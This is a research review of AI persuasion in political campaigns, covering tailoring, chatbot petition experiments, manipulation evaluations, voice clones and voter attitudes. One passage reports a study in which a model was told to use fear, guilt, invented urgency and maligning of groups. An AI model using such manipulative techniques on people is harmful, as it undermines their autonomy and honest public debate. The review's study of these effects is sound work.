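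In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the cumulative effect of partisan media. They found that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week, but calculated that a proper test of whether the effects of several exposures add up would need an unrealistic number of participants. The long-run effect of seeing hundreds of similar AI-generated posts is therefore largely unknown, and sceptics lack good evidence that it is zero.

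### Why the EPPM predicts a gain from tailoring

If exposure is scarce, a campaign might try to use it better by giving each person the message most likely to work on them. The EPPM gives good reason to think this would help, because a message's effect depends on the threat and efficacy each reader perceives.

Of the three pensioners, Ruth feels hopeless, George is only just in danger control and Joan isn't worried. Joan will read on only if a leaflet makes the threat seem serious, but that would push Ruth further into fear control and might push George into it too. A leaflet that only explained how a few hundred votes can decide an election would suit Ruth but give Joan no reason to care.

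A printed leaflet has to compromise between different readers. An AI system could write a separate leaflet for each, or ask each person a question and respond to the answer.

Even if the EPPM is correct, tailoring might add little. A leaflet that described the cuts briefly and spent most of its space on why votes count might do reasonably well with all three people. Tailoring adds only the difference in effect between that leaflet and the ideal message for each reader. In Tannenbaum's review, fear appeals that mentioned efficacy worked fairly well on average, so tailored messages would have to improve on a single message that is already fairly effective.

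### The history of microtargeting

Microtargeting means using personal data to decide who receives which message. It became notorious after the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum, when Cambridge Analytica was accused of using such data to sway voters. Simon says later research has largely debunked these claims, and thinks the same myth has returned with AI.

Some evidence did support the idea. Scientific American describes three studies, involving more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements that matched people's psychological profiles got 40% more clicks and 50% more online purchases than other advertisements. These increases are commercially impressive, but few people click on any advertisement. If 10 people in every thousand would normally click, a 40% increase raises that to 14, and the other 986 still ignore it. Buying a product is also a smaller step than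 abandoning a political party.

Two teams tested microtargeting with language models in 2024 and reached different conclusions. Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality, including when an AI model had done the rewording. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write both generic messages and messages tailored to people's demographic and political details. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than the generic ones.

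Both results could be right. The first team tailored messages to personality and the second to demographics and politics, and personality might be more useful. The difference in which outcomes they measured seems more important to me, because people are poor judges of what persuades them.

Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes attitudes. Tailoring might therefore make an advertisement more appealing without making it more effective. Even on ratings, tailoring had only a modest effect. Stafford points out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that matching an advertisement to someone's personality mattered little compared with the differences between advertisements or between people.

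### Four ways to argue with the same person

Argyle and colleagues tested tailoring and conversation side by side in May 2024. They recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on schools, which asked about parents' control over controversial topics and teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against whatever each person already believed, in one of four ways:

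- **Generic message:** a single message with the strongest general arguments.
- **Tailored message:** a single message that used the person's demographic and political details to choose the strongest argument for them.
- **Direct conversation:** six turns in which GPT-4 gave reasons and answered objections.
- **Motivational interview:** six turns in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, a technique that therapists use.

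The researchers expected the four to be increasingly persuasive in that order, from the generic message to the motivational interview. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the least effective. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. People also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had defended.

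Argyle and colleagues could have missed the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation, so the two results may not conflict. If a static message moves people by 3 points, an advantage of 41% to 52% is 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues say they couldn't reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 points.

They also kept the core arguments much the same in all the conditions, except that the motivational interview relied on what people said themselves. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of interaction, but if AI persuades by supplying more facts, as the information view holds, it also removed one of conversation's main advantages.

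A one-point gain from tailoring could also have gone undetected. Simon, summarising the later British experiments, says that personalisation "can help a bit". Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained the model and what instructions they gave it. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a tailored message is several times as persuasive as a generic one, but not to exclude a small advantage.

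### What the tailored messages left out

None of this tests the EPPM's prediction, because demographic data are a poor guide to perceived efficacy. Ruth and George could be the same age, live on the same street and vote for the same party. A model given only these facts would write them almost the same leaflet, although Ruth needs to hear that her vote could count and George is already fairly confident that his would. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring might work better with information that is harder to obtain.

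Working America's experience suggests that they could be right. Early in the campaign, it ran field experiments in several states to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on people like them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people by polling, past experience and intuition. The responsive groups had been hard to predict. But the canvassers were choosing whom to talk to rather than changing what they said, and the method found persuadable voters only in some elections.

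A chatbot could gauge a voter's sense of efficacy by asking, "Do you think your vote would make any difference?" But only people who are already talking to the chatbot can answer. The tailoring that the EPPM recommends is therefore limited by the same shortage of willing participants as the chatbot itself, unless a campaign can get the answers from a survey or an earlier visit.

### When small effects are enough

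Small effects can still decide elections. Alexander Coppock made this point about the 2016 advertisements in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), and Vargiu and Nai say the same about advertising in general. If the 105 people whom Marsh's advertisement won over would otherwise have voted for her opponent, the margin would change by 210 votes, and the last election was decided by 212.

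This is a fair reply to anyone who says that advertising doesn't matter. It is a weaker argument about AI, because AI's effect is only what it adds to what Marsh could have done without it. If AI made her advertisement 20% more persuasive, she would gain 21 more votes. If it saved her enough money to reach twice as many people, she would gain 105 more. The second case fits Tappin's argument and suggests that AI might help campaigns mainly by saving them money.

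The estimate of 105 votes is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on vote choice runs from about −0.7 to 2.1 points, so Marsh could lose as many as 105 votes or gain as many as 315. Her opponent can also buy advertisements.

### Assistants that people already consult

The exposure problem looks different if voters start the conversation themselves. Someone who wants to know whether Millbrook's emergency department will close may ask a general-purpose AI assistant. Bailey and Torres say that these assistants are increasingly replacing search engines as a source of information. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the main chatbots in March 2025, and they expected the risk of mass persuasion to grow with use. Use has grown a great deal since then.

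By Tappin's reasoning, a slight bias in a popular assistant could matter more than a very persuasive campaign chatbot. Suppose 30% of Millbrook's voters ask an assistant about the election, and its answers slightly favour Marsh, moving their vote choice by one point. That is a tenth of the effect assumed for her own chatbot, but the answers would reach 12,000 people and gain her 120 votes.

People may also be less guarded with an assistant than with a campaign. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a survey in one country in which more than 75% of respondents regarded information from AI as neutral, and nearly one in five said they had changed their opinion about an issue or politician after using a chatbot. The answers are self-reported and there was no comparison group, so some respondents might also have changed their minds if they had read a newspaper instead. Learning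 something accurate from an assistant is also different from being the target of a campaign.

Marsh doesn't control what these assistants tell people, and the companies that run them have the audience she lacks. XYZ expects political strategists to try harder to influence the assistants' answers. A mayoral candidate might publish a clear, well-sourced page about the mayor's powers over the hospital and hope the assistants find it.

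## Whether emotional appeals change opinions or prompt action

Suppose Elena Marsh starts a petition to keep Millbrook's emergency department open. Half of the residents agree with it, and 30% of those who agree will sign, so 15% of residents sign (0.5 × 0.3). If Marsh raised agreement to 55%, 16.5% would sign. If she changed nobody's opinion but got 45% of the people who already agreed to sign, 22.5% would sign, but a survey of opinions would show no change.

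Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, while campaigns often aim emotional appeals at people who already agree with them. Bailey and Torres describe campaign emails, text messages and social media advertisements as designed to provoke an emotional response that leads people to donate or sign something. Someone who thinks AI strengthens fear appeals can therefore accept the results of all the opinion experiments and still object that they measured the wrong thing. The evidence that AI persuades through information is good for opinions, but there is less of it for action.

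### Two experiments with real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions in the same people. Their two petition experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults and ten petitions from real organisations on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

Each participant rated their support for one petition, chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes, rated their support again and then had the chance to sign. The researchers told the models to persuade people to sign but not to reveal this aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants could also help the organisation behind the petition in other ways.

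| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed a donation to the organisation, not to an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus that they donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The clicking result was no longer significant without the petition about child poverty. The effects on signing were consistent across the petitions and at least comparable to those in earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, some of which used face-to-face canvassers.

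Opinions changed much less. In March, the conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed, which would help explain the difference.

### Whether changing minds predicts signing

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much conversations changed opinions and how much they affected signing. In September, they compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and the correlation was 0.05. In March, they compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. If people signed mainly because they had been persuaded, the conversations that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures.

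But 15 and eight data points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the September result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the March result with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for opinions to predict. A moderate relationship could therefore have gone undetected.

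The results for the information prompt are more convincing because the researchers assigned it at random. In September, telling the AI to use facts and evidence about the issue raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the other prompts. In March, the information prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

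Across the September conditions, people's sense of having learned something likewise correlated strongly with the effect on opinions (0.87) but only weakly with the effect on signing (−0.15). The March figures were almost identical.

These results limit the information view but don't refute it. Facts still seem to be a good way to change minds, and even the information strategy raised petition signing by 16.2 points. But a campaign that chose its chatbot's instructions by testing how well they changed opinions could easily choose the ones least effective at getting people to sign a petition.

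### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the March experiment, an AI used each strategy with about 1,000 people, and about 2,000 had a neutral conversation. The last column of the table compares each strategy with Witte's EPPM. This comparison is an interpretation; Hackenburg and colleagues did not design the strategies to test that model.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing | Closest idea in the EPPM |
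|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the strategies below | +23.7 | Depends on the conversation |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 | Self-efficacy |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 | None |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | None |
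| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | None |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | Perhaps threat |
| Impact efficacy | Show that individual actions produce results | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | Response efficacy |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the cause | +16.2 | Perhaps severity |

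The average across all eight strategies was 19.7 points, which implies that the four reported only as a range averaged about 19. Emotional activation was probably close to that, but it could have been as low as 16 or as high as 20. With groups of this size, two strategies could easily differ by two or three points by chance, so the exact order means little. The gap between the combined strategy and issue information is harder to attribute to chance.

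Emotional appeals prompted people to act, but helping people make a plan worked at least as well and needs no strong emotion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the strategies differed much more in their effects on opinions, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. If almost any reasonable request gets supporters to sign, reach matters more than the choice of appeal, as Tappin argued.

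### What the strategies say about threat and efficacy

Emotional activation looks the most like traditional campaigning of the AI's strategies, but it wasn't a fear appeal. The AI used vivid imagery, encouraged people to take someone else's perspective, and presented the issue as an injustice rather than a danger to the participant. Most people who signed the petition about pigs were not worried about their own safety. Moral outrage is closer to anger than to fear, and anger seems to increase political participation at least as much as fear does.

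The good results for planning and the decent results for impact efficacy are roughly what Witte's model would predict. A supporter who hasn't signed may already think the problem is serious and need only a plan, or a reason to believe another signature will help. Hearing more about how bad the problem is would then add little, which could explain why issue information came last.

But the results fit less well with Bigsby and Albarracín's review, in which response efficacy seemed to matter more than self-efficacy. In the petition experiment, planning did slightly better than evidence of impact, though the difference may be due to chance. Planning may work by keeping people from putting off the task rather than by raising self-efficacy, since hardly anyone doubts that they can type their name into a form.

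Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary threat and efficacy separately, so the experiment can't show whether efficacy helped because people felt threatened or would have helped anyway. An experiment with Marsh's chatbot could test this by describing the closure in either alarming or mild terms, and either explaining how petitions had stopped similar closures or leaving this out.

### Fear in AI conversations

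An experiment on manipulation comes closer to testing the effect of fear. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They had the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argue for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health.

The researchers told the model in one version to use specific manipulative techniques, including appealing to fear and guilt, inventing urgency and maligning other groups. In the other version, they gave it the same goal but didn't ask for these techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

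In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the researchers asked for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear were among the most common techniques in both cases.

Both versions were better than the cards at strengthening people's opinions, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these outcomes, and donations did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. More than tripling the rate of manipulation therefore had no detectable political benefit. It sometimes helped outside politics, where the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's views about an investment and at reversing their preference between two food supplements.

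This is some of the best evidence that frightening language adds little to an AI's political arguments, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers varied eight techniques together, so fear could have made the AI more persuasive while maligning people made it less so. The petition measure also mixes persuasion with mobilisation. After the conversation, people saw a petition that matched whatever opinion they now held, and a signature counted only if the petition supported the AI's side. An AI that changed someone's mind could therefore gain a signature without making that person any more willing to sign petitions.

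### Letters from 2050

A written message can't adapt to a supporter's doubts or ask for a pledge. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could still influence people by arousing emotion. In their study, 1,654 American parents each read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not.

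Some parents read a neutral, factual report. Others read AI-generated letters that presented the same content as the experience of a person living in 2050. For a third group, the AI wrote the letters as if they came from the parent's own child, using the child's name, age and location. The parents then rated their support for a package of climate policies and could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

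| Difference from the factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63† | +0.54† |
| Fear about climate change | No significant change | No significant change |
| How likely the good future seemed (1 to 7) | −0.42† | −0.30† |
| Support for the climate policies (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Share who donated | +3 points | +4 points |

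A dagger (†) marks statistically significant differences.

The letters made parents feel more for people in the future but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations. Using the parent's own child made no significant difference either, which is more evidence that personal details add less than one might expect. The donation results are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a rise of 9 or 10 points, so the letters could have raised donations modestly.

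The experiment resembles a test that could separate the effect of facts from the effect of fear, because it changed only how the content was presented. But the letters didn't make parents more afraid, so it couldn't separate the two. Parents who were more afraid did support the policies more, but this may be because people who already favour climate policies worry more about the climate.

The fall in how likely the good future seemed may matter because people who doubt that society will ever act have less reason to think their own support will achieve anything. The letters may have raised empathy but lowered something like the EPPM's response efficacy, with the two effects cancelling out. Powdthavee and colleagues also suspect that offsetting reactions explain the result, but they found this pattern in exploratory analyses and advise caution.

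The parents who stayed in the analysis may not be typical. As planned, the researchers excluded anyone who didn't open both scenarios, which left 659 people in the group with the factual report but only 515 and 480 in the groups with letters. If the groups started out at about the same size, the letters lost considerably more readers than the report did. This suggests that emotional writing doesn't necessarily hold people's attention. The parents who finished the letters were probably more interested than average, so the lack of a clear effect on policy support is more striking.

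### Better-written petitions without more signatures

The parents in the climate study read their letters because researchers had paid them to. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied unpaid readers on the petition website Change.org. In 2023, the site added a tool that could draft a petition from a short description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before people in Australia.

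Corpus and colleagues used this delay as a natural experiment. They measured how petitions changed in the three countries with the tool and subtracted the change in Australia over the same period. The difference should be the effect of access, as long as petitions in all four countries would otherwise have kept following the same trend, as they had before the tool arrived.

When petition writers had access to the tool, their petitions were about 55 words longer, with a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. Readers in a separate rating task judged them much more persuasive (d = 0.86). However, the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (confidence interval −7.74 to −1.55). The share that received a comment within a month didn't change significantly.

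One possible reason is that the petitions became more alike. Before the AI tool, good writing predicted success, perhaps because it showed that someone cared enough to put in effort. Once anyone could produce it in minutes, the link weakened or reversed. The drop might also be specific to an early tool that a little over half of petition writers used. Either way, the result is another reason not to judge a message by how persuasive people think it is.

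Oddly, AI conversations greatly increased petition signing, but AI-written petitions did not. In the conversations, the AI spoke to one person for several minutes, responded to their doubts and asked them to sign immediately, whereas a visitor to Change.org can leave at any time.

### Raising money by showing results

In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used impact efficacy alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The researchers compared it with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After a text conversation, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

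Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave more. So messages about efficacy can prompt action without any obvious threat, though the cause itself is emotive.

The result doesn't show that efficacy works better than emotion, because the researchers tested only one set of instructions. People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on arousing their emotions and on every other mechanism the researchers asked about. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The canvassers also had to type, although their experience was in fundraising for a firm that relies on personal contact.

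About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these new donations.

### From a signature to a vote

All of these actions are small. Signing a petition takes a minute and means giving up a little privacy, and a donation from a £1 bonus costs pennies that the person didn't have an hour earlier. People also acted straight after the conversation, whereas Marsh needs her supporters to remember on Thursday what her chatbot told them the week before, and then to go out and vote.

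The effect of an AI conversation might fade before election day. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after AI conversations about policy, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign keeps a signature or donation even if the person later changes their mind, but it can lose a vote if they change their mind before voting. The petition results therefore probably overstate how much a single conversation would raise turnout. Planning might help people follow through after the delay, since psychologists developed specific plans called implementation intentions to get people to do what they already mean to do.

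The causes were also unusually sympathetic. Few people oppose protecting trees or helping disabled children, although some petitions, such as the one on asylum seekers' right to work, were more divisive. Nobody argued against signing, and the researchers paid people to take part.

In elections, an appeal that excites supporters can put other voters off. Populist rhetoric, for example, offers voters both a threat and someone to blame by pitting ordinary people against a conspiring elite. *Winning votes and changing minds*, a survey experiment, found that such rhetoric helps politicians convince and mobilise their supporters but makes it harder to win over anyone else. Yaoyao Dai argues in *Don't exaggerate the importance of populism* that populism alone does little to attract votes, and that researchers may be crediting it with the appeal of the policies that come with it. If frightening AI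 messages also mobilise supporters but put other voters off, a campaign should send them only to people who already agree, which is easier in private conversations than in a public advertisement.

None of the AI experiments on action measured voting, but a field experiment with human campaigners did. In *Campaigning Against Populism*, researchers worked with an opposition party during the 2019 Philippine Senate election. Campaigners explained the party's policies to voters in person, and in some places they added an activity meant to create positive emotions. Explaining the policies increased the party's vote share, while the emotional activity increased engagement with the campaign. So information can sometimes win votes as well as change opinions, at least when a person delivers it and voters don't know the party well.

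## Whether charisma works without a human leader

In the Philippine experiment, campaigners met voters in person. Elena Marsh could also meet voters in person and give a speech written by an AI model. She could instead stay at home and publish audio in a clone of her voice, or have a chatbot speak to voters under its own name rather than hers. Each option removes more of what a human leader contributes than the one before.

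| | AI writes Marsh's speech | AI clones Marsh's voice or face | A chatbot speaks as itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | From the AI, with her approval | From Marsh, her staff or the AI | From the AI |
| Voice and gesture | Her own | An imitation of hers | Synthetic, or none |
| Personal history | Her own, if the stories are true | Her own | None |
| Risk taken | She can lose the election | She can lose the election | None |
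| Accountability | Voters can blame her | Voters can blame her if she approved it | Voters can blame only whoever runs it |

The items in the lower rows are the hardest to fake. If charisma is a signal, a vow to save the emergency department is credible because a mayor who breaks it may lose the next election, and "We saved the fire station" is credible because Marsh was there. A chatbot can write both sentences, but it doesn't run for office and wasn't there when the station was saved.

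### AI as a speechwriter

AI can easily produce the verbal charismatic tactics in bulk. In *Harnessing Large Language Models*, Saeid, Krügl and colleagues (2024) set out to build a program to detect the nine verbal tactics, which researchers had been identifying by hand. For training examples, they had ChatGPT write about 10,000 sentences for each tactic, modelled on governors' speeches. One prompt gave ChatGPT six sentences that set ambitious goals and asked for 1,232 more. The researchers checked the output manually and trained a smaller language model, BERT, on most of it. BERT then identified the tactics in the remaining sentences with 98.96% accuracy.

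That figure probably overstates how well the program works, because the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences. A real politician's metaphors may be harder to spot. A sentence can also contain a contrast or a three-part list and still be dull. But a campaign could use such a program to score a draft, then have a chatbot rewrite it until the score rose.

Some Indonesian candidates may have bought something similar in 2024. The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024), a Reuters report, describes Pemilu.AI, an app that used OpenAI's models to write speeches and slogans for particular constituencies. Its developer claimed to have sold the service to 700 legislative candidates, which Reuters couldn't confirm. Candidates chose how they wanted to come across, and the developer said the most popular choices were "humble" and "religious". If two rivals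 in one constituency both chose "humble", voters couldn't learn much about either candidate from the humble tone of their speeches.

This could eventually make charismatic language less useful to politicians, much as good writing stopped predicting success on Change.org once petition writers had an AI tool. Listeners may be slow to adjust, though, because people tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In *Computational Charisma*, Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues (2023) therefore expect that a machine could seem charismatic just by imitating the right cues, but they offer this as a blueprint and didn't test it.

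The same error helps a candidate who reads out someone else's words. Voters have long known that politicians use speechwriters, but they still give the politician credit for a moving speech. If Marsh delivers an AI-written speech herself, the research on human leaders should apply fairly well, as long as the stories in the speech are true. If the model invented her neighbour Joe and his daughter, as it easily could, a local reporter could easily find out.

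### Charisma in text, audio and video

Most voters will encounter Marsh's speech on a screen, where charisma may be much weaker. *Virtual charismatic leadership and signaling theory* (Ernst, Banks and colleagues, 2021) combines new experiments from the United States, Austria, France, India and Mexico with earlier ones. When the leader spoke in person, charismatic tactics improved people's performance on a task by d = 0.52 across four experiments. In six virtual experiments, the average effect was 0.01, with results ranging from −0.25 to 0.17.

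Ernst (2020), in *An Examination of the Effects of Charismatic Leadership on Follower Performance*, found that people who watched a charismatic speech on video still rated the speaker as more competent, more influential and more like a typical leader. So a candidate could gain admirers online without getting them to do more. However, the in-person and virtual experiments used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference in results.

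In a field experiment, Nieken (2022), *Charisma in the gig economy*, gave gig workers a neutral or a charismatic message as text, audio or video. With the neutral message, workers who got the video produced less than those who got text or audio. With the charismatic message, output didn't differ significantly between the three. Workers also produced more with the charismatic video than with the neutral one, which is more encouraging for video than the results of Ernst and colleagues. One reading is that a flat performance on video is worse than no video, in which case a campaign would do better to publish the script than a wooden synthetic video of it.

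Words seem to have some effect without a performance. *Effect of Charismatic Signaling in Social Media Settings* counted charismatic signals in TED talks and tweets. Talks with more verbal signals had more views, and viewers found them more inspiring, even after allowing for the speaker's attractiveness and non-verbal behaviour. Tweets with more signals got more retweets. But nobody assigned the signals at random, and popular speakers may simply get more coaching.

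### Imran Khan's voice from prison

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in jail as the February 2024 general election approached. The authorities had barred his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), from holding rallies, and censors had banned him from radio and television. According to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023), he sent his team a shorthand script in December, lawyers expanded it, and the party used a voice-cloning tool to turn the result into audio. The party played the speech at the end of a five-hour online rally, which drew more than 4.5 million viewers across three platforms.

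The party labelled the speech "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes", but a party official told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that people believed Khan had really delivered it. The official described the clone as a 60 to 65 per cent match and said the speech began and ended with Khan's real voice. This was one official's impression, but it suggests that people don't always notice a label.

The AI clone supplied only the sound of Khan's voice, letting supporters hear from a leader they already had. *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) recounts that Khan captained Pakistan to its first cricket World Cup win in 1992, founded the party in 1996 and became prime minister in 2018. He was also in prison, which is about as great a sacrifice as a politician can make to signal commitment.

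Accountability was weaker. Freedom House's *Pakistan at the Polls* reports that the party said Khan had approved this speech and a second one after the election. Supporters couldn't check this with Khan, who was unable to appear in public to confirm or correct anything. In the second speech, the party used his cloned voice to claim a two-thirds majority. In the official results, candidates backed by the party won the most seats but not a majority, and its rivals formed the government.

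Only the first speech could have won votes, because voting was over by the second. *The rise, and fall, and rise again of Imran Khan*, a New York Times article in the Deccan Herald, credits Khan's message with galvanising young people and mentions the AI speeches as one way he spread it. But people could have responded to the message without the clone, and anyone who sat through a five-hour party rally probably supported him already. Freedom House also credits a well-organised opposition and voters' anger at the military's interference. To find out what the clone added, the party would have had to play the cloned speech in some randomly chosen areas and have a colleague read the same text in others.

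### Prabowo Subianto's cartoon

Khan's clone was meant to resemble him as closely as possible, but in Indonesia's presidential election the same month, Prabowo Subianto's campaign used AI to make its candidate seem like someone else. Prabowo, a 72-year-old former special forces commander, had lost two presidential elections as a fiery nationalist. His campaign used the image generator Midjourney to produce a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him making finger hearts and cradling his cat. According to The Star, posts tagged #Prabowo had about 19 billion views on TikTok. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that her main reason for planning to vote for him was that he was *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly.

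A cartoon with a cat uses few of the twelve charismatic tactics. It better fits another model that Schuller and colleagues describe, in which charisma combines influence with affability. Voters already associated the general with power, so the cartoon may have supplied the affability and may also have helped them forget why people had once feared him. Ross Tapsell calls this "toxic positivity" in Inside Indonesia's *Indonesia's election year* and argues that it blocked criticism. Fact-checkers who had prepared for disinformation and hate speech had nothing to correct.

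Prabowo won 58% of the vote, but he was already far ahead in the polls when Reuters interviewed the shopkeeper, and his win has good explanations that don't involve AI. His running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo (Jokowi). Fulcrum's *Assessing Prabowo-Gibran's Victory*, which uses exit poll data, says that Prabowo's support kept rising after he picked Gibran, while support for a rival who had also appealed to Jokowi's voters fell sharply. *Jokowi's Pyrrhic Victory* adds that the president mobilised state resources to help the pair win. New Mandala's *Explaining the Prabowo landslide* partly credits Prabowo's lasting appeal as a strongman, which may have won him some voters who ignored the cartoon.

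Younger voters did favour Prabowo. In an exit poll that Sumaktoyo cites, about 66% of voters under 26 chose him. If the same was true of everyone under 30, who made up 31% of voters, his support among older people would have been about 54%, since 0.31 × 66 + 0.69 × 54 ≈ 58. Even if the cartoon explained the whole age gap, he would have won about 54% without it, still above the 50% he needed to avoid a second round. This is only a rough check, because older voters saw the billboards too.

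### A speaker with no past

Khan and Prabowo were famous long before anyone cloned or drew them, so an AI speaker with no history of its own is a harder test. The most direct evidence comes from a small, nonpolitical master's thesis, *Perceiving Charisma Through Avatars and Humans* (vom Kolke, 2025). It used Antonakis and colleagues' videos of an actor giving the two speeches for Birmingham Children's Hospital, one charismatic and one neutral. It added videos of an AI avatar of similar age and build giving the same speeches, with gestures and changes of pitch. Each of the 137 participants watched one of the four videos.

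| | Charisma (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, charismatic speech | 4.24 | 3.88 |
| Human, neutral speech | 3.49 | 3.36 |
| Avatar, charismatic speech | 3.23 | 3.02 |
| Avatar, neutral speech | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The charisma ratings are adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, work experience and familiarity with AI.

People found the human more charismatic and trustworthy than the avatar. The charismatic speech raised the human's charisma rating by 0.75 points but the avatar's by only 0.10, an increase that could easily be chance. These effects differ by 0.65 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.2 calculated from the thesis's standard errors. When both gave the neutral speech, the human's lead in charisma wasn't significant. The human therefore seems to have been rated more charismatic mainly because the charismatic tactics worked better for the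 human than for the avatar.

vom Kolke recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and excluded 101 of the original 238, mostly for incomplete answers. The experiment used one actor and one avatar, and the avatar spoke faster. Participants learned that it was AI only at the end, but most said they had noticed, so a better avatar might do better. Trust and charisma were also so closely correlated (r = 0.86) that people may have been reporting a single overall impression.

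No one had to do anything for the hospital, and the avatar didn't answer questions. The charisma ratings came from a questionnaire that Nieken tested in a separate study. Charismatic tactics raised scores on it, but the scores didn't predict the results of the gig-work experiment. Chatbots have changed people's opinions and raised money without a face or a life story, so an AI system that can't be charismatic may still be persuasive.

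### Whether voters punish campaigns for using AI

Marsh might worry more about whether people will resent her for using a chatbot than about the chatbot's charm. In April 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 Americans about 15 ways campaigns use AI. For some of these uses, the table shows the share of respondents who were worried and the share who thought the use broke campaign norms.

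| Use of AI | Worried | Broke norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |
| Writing | 63% | 55% |
| Harmless deepfakes | 56% | 57% |
| Automated interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Deceptive deepfakes that promote the candidate | 72% | 69% |

People were most critical of deception, but they also objected to automated interactions, which are closest to a campaign chatbot.

In a later experiment, the researchers told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and Independents about candidates' deceptive uses of AI and told the rest nothing. Partisans thought their own party had broken the rules, but they liked it no less. Opponents' and Independents' opinions of the party didn't change significantly either. In another experiment, hearing about AI deception raised support for a complete halt to AI development and use from 29% to 38%. People seem to have blamed the technology more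 than the politicians.

A second study, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), found clearer penalties. The researchers asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade. The table shows differences on seven-point scales.

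| | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Would have a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
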